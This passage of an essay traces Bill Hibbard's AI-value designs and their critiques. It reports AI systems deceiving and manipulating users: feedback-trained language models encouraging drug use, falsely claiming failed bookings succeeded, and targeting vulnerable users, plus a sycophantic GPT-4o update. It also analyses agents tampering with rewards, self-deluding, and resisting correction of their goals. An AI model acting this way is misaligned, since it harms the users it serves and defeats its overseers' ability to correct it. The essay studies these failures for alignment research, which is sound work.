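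### The error Hibbard admitted

Ten years later Hibbard accepted a version of this objection. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), a note of a few paragraphs, he wrote that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He applied the criticism to the whole line of papers from 2001 to 2008, including those that had replaced the fixed recogniser and moved from momentary happiness to life satisfaction.

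Suppose a person's satisfaction is the quality of their life minus what they expect from it. Raising the quality by 3 then has the same effect on the score as lowering the expectation by 3. Better housing, health and work for billions of people would take enormous effort, while lowering their expectations might take one change to the water supply, so the machine would have an incentive to lower expectations. The recogniser would be correct in either case, because the people really would be satisfied.

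Hibbard called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning and cited two earlier descriptions of it. One is on page 239 of a 2005 book by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, whose theory describes an ideal reward-maximising agent called AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a short review of that theory, considers what AIXI would do if it were released into society. It says AIXI would probably not hack its own reward system, as a drug user does, because an early death would deprive it of later reward. It also lists manipulating or threatening a teacher as a way to get more reward, and this carries no such penalty.

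In his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner has only one goal, to get as much reward as it can. Its designers can arrange for reward to arrive when the machine does what they want, but a capable machine can change that arrangement. It will leave the arrangement alone only while doing so is the best way to get reward. In Hibbard's design, improving people's lives earns reward only if it makes them satisfied, so the machine has reason to alter their minds directly. Dewey proposed instead a machine that treats people's goals as unknown and learns them from evidence.

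The error Hibbard admitted is very close to the objections of 2003 and 2006. Euphoride and Powell's pleasure centres also raise the score by altering people, and Powell's remark about satisfaction centres describes almost exactly what Hibbard conceded six years later, though Hibbard did not mention Powell or the drug in the note. His version improves on the earlier ones because it does not depend on people ending up in a stupor that everyone would recognise as a disaster.

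Hibbard wanted the machine to influence people, so forbidding it to do so would not be a workable fix. In 2005 he expected machines that value everyone's happiness to try to reduce xenophobia, and he recommended education as the best way to do that. A teacher who makes a student less afraid of strangers changes what the student wants, and the student may be happier as a result. Under Hibbard's design, drugging the student would earn the machine the same reward as teaching, if both produced the same satisfaction.

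Hibbard ended the note by calling the smiley-face argument "moot", because he had now admitted the true error. He was right about his own proposal, since a design that fails even with a perfect recogniser would fail whether or not the recogniser confused smiley faces with people. He still believed that Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that confusion. Other designs still face the classification problem, because a machine that never alters people can still be wrong about what they value. Hibbard regarded his old idea as superseded by the design in his 2012 conference paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*.

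### Systems trained on approval

Nobody has built Hibbard's machine, but companies train chatbots partly on whether users like the answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training can lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, talk to users played by other language models. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the highest and lowest rated ones. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

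The experiment used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings. In one, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as the temptation to take drugs. In another, they asked for help with a booking that would fail because of a software error. The other two settings covered political questions and advice to people hesitating over something harmful. At first the model behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political views, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

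In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers made most of the therapy users independent-minded and only a few gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

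Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from falsely claiming success to a subtler tactic, talking users out of booking at all.

The behaviour that Williams and colleagues describe differs in an important way from Hibbard's error. They call it "feedback gaming" because the model exploits weaknesses that users already have. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to what people want, so a machine that modified people to make them easier to satisfy would be tampering. The setting with hesitant users comes closest to this. The model plays down the dangers of what the user is hesitating over, and the user goes ahead and enjoys it, which raises the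 later ratings. The model therefore gets a higher score by changing what happens to the person who gives it. However, the researchers wrote that enjoyment into the simulation and acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its behaviour scores looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. By the Sunday after the release the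 company could see the problem, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

This supports Hibbard's belief that early machines would give small warnings that people could act on. It also shows that approval is a poor way to detect problems, because the users' ratings were misleading and the doubts came from testers using their own judgement. Neither case tests a perfect recogniser, since a thumbs-up is a much cruder signal than life satisfaction. But both support the part of Dewey's argument about incentives, that training on approval can favour pleasing people over serving them when the two conflict. The evidence leaves open whether such training would also produce lasting changes in what people want.

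OpenAI's first remedy was much like the one Hibbard had chosen twenty years earlier. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help users who enjoy flattery today and regret it next month, but it may do little for those who come to depend on flattery, because they could keep reporting satisfaction for years. Optimising for long-term satisfaction could also give a system more reason to shape its users. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. However, the training was unstable, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-term training improve.

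## How the 2012 design replaces reward with a learned model

Hibbard admitted in 2012 that his machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. A machine that works for reward can get a high score even more directly, by altering what it sees. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent can send the box a small program, which then determines what the agent observes. Self-delusion means using such a device to raise the score without changing the world.

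Suppose reward runs from 0 to 1 and arrives as part of the observation, and the agent assigns probability *p* to the existence of a box that always gives a reward of 1. If it tries to use the box, its expected reward is at least *p*. If it works honestly, it gets an average of *r* in a world with a box. Ring and Orseau allow it the maximum of 1 in a world without one, so the expected reward from honest work is at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The box is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). With *r* at 0.6, that threshold is 1/1.4, or about 71%. At *p* = 0.75, for example, the expected reward is at least 0.75 from trying the box and at most 0.70 from honest work.

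Increasing the agent's reward for honest work only raises the threshold, to about 91% when *r* is 0.9, and an agent that explores can become arbitrarily confident in the box. Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would use the box too. Of the four kinds they considered, only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on it, because it can't learn anything about the world from the box. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued, similarly, that AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser, would seize control of its reward channel.

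### Scoring the world behind the observations

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) kept the box and changed what the agent's score depends on. A utility function assigns a score to each possible course of events, and the agent tries to make that score high. Most of Ring and Orseau's agents compute it from what they observe. Hibbard's agent computes it from its environment model, its learned account of how the world works and what state the world is in. Hibbard explained the idea with his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He cared about their happiness, which he could not improve by altering what he saw, and he judged them happy because his picture of the world had them resting in the kitchen.

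The agent first looks for the likeliest explanation of its history *h*, the record of everything it has done and observed:

λ(*h*) = argmax_*q* P(*h* | *q*) ρ(*q*)

*q* is a program that might describe the world, and P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that it would produce the observations in *h*. The prior ρ(*q*) halves with every extra bit of program length, favouring simple explanations. "Argmax" means the *q* that makes the product of these two terms largest. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 gives that sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as large, so its product is larger. A long run of mostly 1s would reverse the result.

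The agent then scores the hidden states of the program it has chosen:

*u*(*h*) = Σ_*z* P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u_q*(*h*, *z*)

Each *z* is one possible history of the hidden part of the world, and the agent weights the utility of each *z* by its probability. If utility is 1 when a patient is healthy and 0 otherwise, an agent that is 90% sure the patient is healthy calculates a utility of 0.9.

One of the paper's two example environments works like a hidden switch that keeps its position for four steps, then resets at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position. It can be certain of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent also has an override that lets it choose what its display shows. With the override on, it cannot see the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the override off. An agent scored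 on whether its guess matched the display would keep the override on and score 1 every time.

The agent must first learn that the switch and the display are different things. It can learn this by turning the override on for a step or two and then off again. The display then goes back to its earlier value, so something behind the display must have stored it.

This answer to the delusion box is neat but limited. Hibbard showed by example, without a general proof, that such agents avoid self-delusion. He also noted that the argument requires some randomness in the world, because an agent that knew the rules of a fully predictable world would lose nothing by blinding itself. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a 2013 note by Hibbard, points out that an inaccurate model can be a more urgent problem than self-delusion, as it would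 be for someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Why the agent keeps its goal

Hibbard proved that an agent that gains nothing from the delusion box under its present utility function also won't rewrite that function. This strengthens his 2002 reply to Yudkowsky about self-modification. In the proof, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the policy, or complete rule for choosing, that it will follow next. It scores every such pair with its present utility function. Suppose switching to another policy scored strictly higher than keeping the current one. Then after at least one possible observation, the other policy would still score higher. The utility of that moment is the same for both, so the other policy's next choice must score higher than the current policy's next choice. But this is impossible, because the current policy by definition picks the highest-scoring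 pair.

The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it changes policy only for a strict gain, and that nothing in its environment can read or write its program. The last assumption is doubtful for a physical machine. It matters, for example, when others can see an agent's goal, because the agent may then have reason to change that goal to convince them that it will cooperate (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). The proof also applies to every utility function, including a mistaken one.

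### Ratings from people as they are now

A model-based utility function alone still allows the error Hibbard admitted. If a machine drugs people until they are satisfied, an accurate model will represent them as satisfied. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard therefore changed whose judgement the machine uses.

Hibbard began with a circular problem, which is that a machine needs great learning ability to find out what people value, but building such a machine is not safe until it knows. People cannot simply write their values down either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had picked it. Hibbard hoped that machines could learn values from large amounts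 of human behaviour, just as translation programs had learned languages better from examples than from linguists' rules.

His solution uses two agents. An observing agent learns a model of the world, including each person's values, but never acts in the world. Many simpler programs talk with people on its behalf, and in the book each program talks with only one person, so that none can build a model of society. When the observation period ends, the observing agent only reports λ(*h*). Hibbard proved that it has no incentive to distort the report, because the history it must explain has already ended and it doesn't predict the report's effects.

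An acting agent then uses the model to choose its actions. For each possible future, it shows the modelled version of each person an interactive simulation of that future and asks for a rating from 0 to 1. In Hibbard's first version, the rating came from each person as they would be in that future. In his final version, it comes from each person as they are when the acting agent starts work. Suppose someone today would rate an active life at 0.8 and a drugged one at 0.1, but once drugged would rate the drugged life at 1.0. The first version favours the drugged life, by 1.0 to 0.8, while the final version favours the active life, by 0.8 to 0.1.

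Because people with today's expectations do the rating, the machine no longer has the incentive Hibbard had admitted to, which was to lower people's expectations. The design also counts people's objections to what would be done to them. A woman who dreads brain surgery can give a low rating to a future that includes it, even if she would be content afterwards.

The acting agent averages the ratings over a fixed list of the people alive at the start. Without the list, it could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. If two people each rate a future at 0.4, adding eight who rate it at 1.0 lifts the average to 0.88. In the book, as in his 2004 design, people who die still count at the lowest value, which is 0 here.

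Before averaging, the agent passes each rating through a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that helping the worst off counts for more. Hibbard did not specify the curve. If it were *f*(*x*) = (3*x* − *x*²)/2, for example, raising a person's rating from 0.1 to 0.3 would add 0.26, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 would add 0.14. Hibbard later called this weighting a hack, but said there seemed to be no good theoretical answer.

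Hibbard proved that the search for the most likely model is finite, because a program that just lists the observations always fits them, and much longer programs score too low to beat it. But the number of programs left to check is astronomical, and he acknowledged that the universe lacks the resources to compute the design's equations exactly. He also did not prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour.

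### Matching words to the model

Yudkowsky had argued that labelled examples do not settle how a machine will classify new cases. The same problem can return when a designer writes a utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model, and Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this exist. He considers the case where nothing matches and the agent fails or keeps looking. A wrong match is more dangerous, because the agent would continue as if the match were correct.

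Everitt and colleagues, who credit Hibbard with the idea of basing reward on an agent's beliefs, show how a reward function can misread those beliefs. Suppose a model stores 90% confidence that the world is in state 1, and 10% that it is in state 2, as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the numbers in the old order would then encourage the opposite behaviour. They conclude that the method works only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly, since otherwise the agent may gain reward from beliefs that the function misreads.

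The two-agent design makes this problem much smaller because the modelled people do the judging, so nobody has to define happiness. Building Yudkowsky's tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!" would not help the machine either, since the ratings come from a model of people as they were before it could build any. The remaining tasks are to find each listed person in the model, recognise their answer and decide whether they are still alive in a given future. That last decision is hard for patients on life support or people who have moved their minds into computers. For young children, Hibbard would ask the parents or guardians.

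A harder question is whether modelled people could approve a bad future. Hibbard conceded that they visit the future rather than live in it, but thought most people would still give a catastrophe a low rating. That seems right for catastrophes a visitor can see. However, each tour covers only a short stretch of time, and the acting agent adds up ratings over the whole future. The woman may give the day of her surgery a terrible rating but give good ratings to fifty years in which she looks busy and cheerful, unless those later tours reveal how she came to be that way. The machine also compares an enormous number of futures and picks the highest-rated, so even without intending to deceive anyone, it favours futures that happen to make a good impression on visitors.

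### When values change

Ratings fixed in 2012 would eventually impose the values of 2012 on people whose values had changed. Hibbard asked whether we would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries, and concluded that the acting agent must periodically relearn people's values. He suggested that the people already on the list could agree on whom to add, which brings back the circularity of his 2004 design.

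His proof about self-modification does not cover these updates, because he builds them into the machine rather than letting it choose them. In the book he saw that this creates a conflict, since a machine whose goal is to satisfy today's ratings may calculate that it should remove the updates. It could also leave the updates in place and try to keep people's values from changing, so that its goal stays the same.

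Everitt and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which they illustrate with a small grid world. The agent starts with a faulty reward for collecting rocks, and visiting its user would change this to a reward for collecting diamonds. An agent that takes the change into account when planning avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. But an agent that plans as if its present reward would last forever has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and ends up collecting diamonds. An acting agent built this way would have no reason to block Hibbard's updates, but it would also have no reason to protect its utility function from accidents.

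Even when a design accepts updates, its designer must still decide whose values should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers. One, called "initial reward", judges everything by what the person wanted at the start, and Hibbard's rule has the same form. The paper tests it on an example in which an AI system can turn a person named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates being shown conspiracies at −100 before he is converted and at +100 afterwards. A system that scores each moment by Bob's rating at that moment converts him, because the later gains soon outweigh the first loss. Judging by his initial values prevents this.

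But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the same rule keeps him one and pulls him back whenever he loses interest. Relearning his values may not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories. The rule can also lead people to reject the values it follows. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial wish persuades him to become a poet and keeps him in that life.

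Carroll and colleagues found that all eight answers have flaws. Some reward influencing people in ways they may not want, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. Their deliberately simple examples show that these failures are possible, but not how common they would be. Still, they give reason to doubt that a better formula would make Hibbard's choice unnecessary.

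*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which caps how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and over a given period. For Hibbard's machine, these caps would leave room for education and rule out sudden conversions, but the machine could still make people slightly easier to please each year, up to the limit. The knowledge that Hibbard's design depends on also makes such steering easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system with a detailed picture of someone's values and weaknesses could gradually replace that person's wishes with its own aims while appearing only to serve them.

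### Reception

The Singularity Institute, whose guidelines Hibbard had attacked in 2003, took a friendly interest in this work. Between April and July 2012, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated him by letter in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser largely agreed but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". He said that getting the first superintelligence to maximise human values would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. He also doubted that anyone knew precisely enough what "human" or "values" meant to put them into a utility function.

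Hibbard replied that no solution was perfect but a range of them were adequate, and that all the adequate ones would give human extinction almost the lowest possible value. Muehlhauser objected that some people would accept a painless extinction if it ended all suffering, and that many other futures would be hateful too, such as one that supplied everything except novelty.

Hibbard repeated the extinction argument in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, concluding that no unintended action by the machine would cause extinction. This doesn't follow, even if everyone rates extinction at 0, because the machine could still choose a plan that risks extinction if the plan's other outcomes are rated highly enough. For example, a plan with a 5% risk of extinction and a 95% chance of a future rated 0.95 has an expected rating of about 0.90, which is higher than that of a safe future rated 0.8.

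The two men also disagreed about priorities. Hibbard worried less about a machine that failed to learn human values than about one that learned them accurately but served only its rich and powerful owners. Muehlhauser was just as worried about well-meaning builders who did not take unintended consequences seriously.

The institute awarded *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* its Turing Prize at a conference in Oxford that December. Hobson (2012) reports in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* that the prize was for work that both raised awareness of the problem and made technical progress on it. Hibbard released *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014 and revised it in 2015. Its title page lists the institute, under its new name, as one of his two affiliations. In the book, he credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warning about machines that cause harm by following simple instructions.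 He also admits that his design is "collectivist and intrusive", which went against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepted this because he thought competing machines, each serving a different owner, would be more dangerous.

Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, wrote that the prize-winning paper had been largely forgotten. He felt vindicated by the AI researcher Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which also proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. The two designs handle uncertainty differently. Russell wants a machine never to rule out any preferences that people might logically have, whereas Hibbard's machine picks the most likely model of the world and discards the rest. Hibbard also asked how people today would rate a future in which their own values had changed, a question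 his design leaves to the modelled people.
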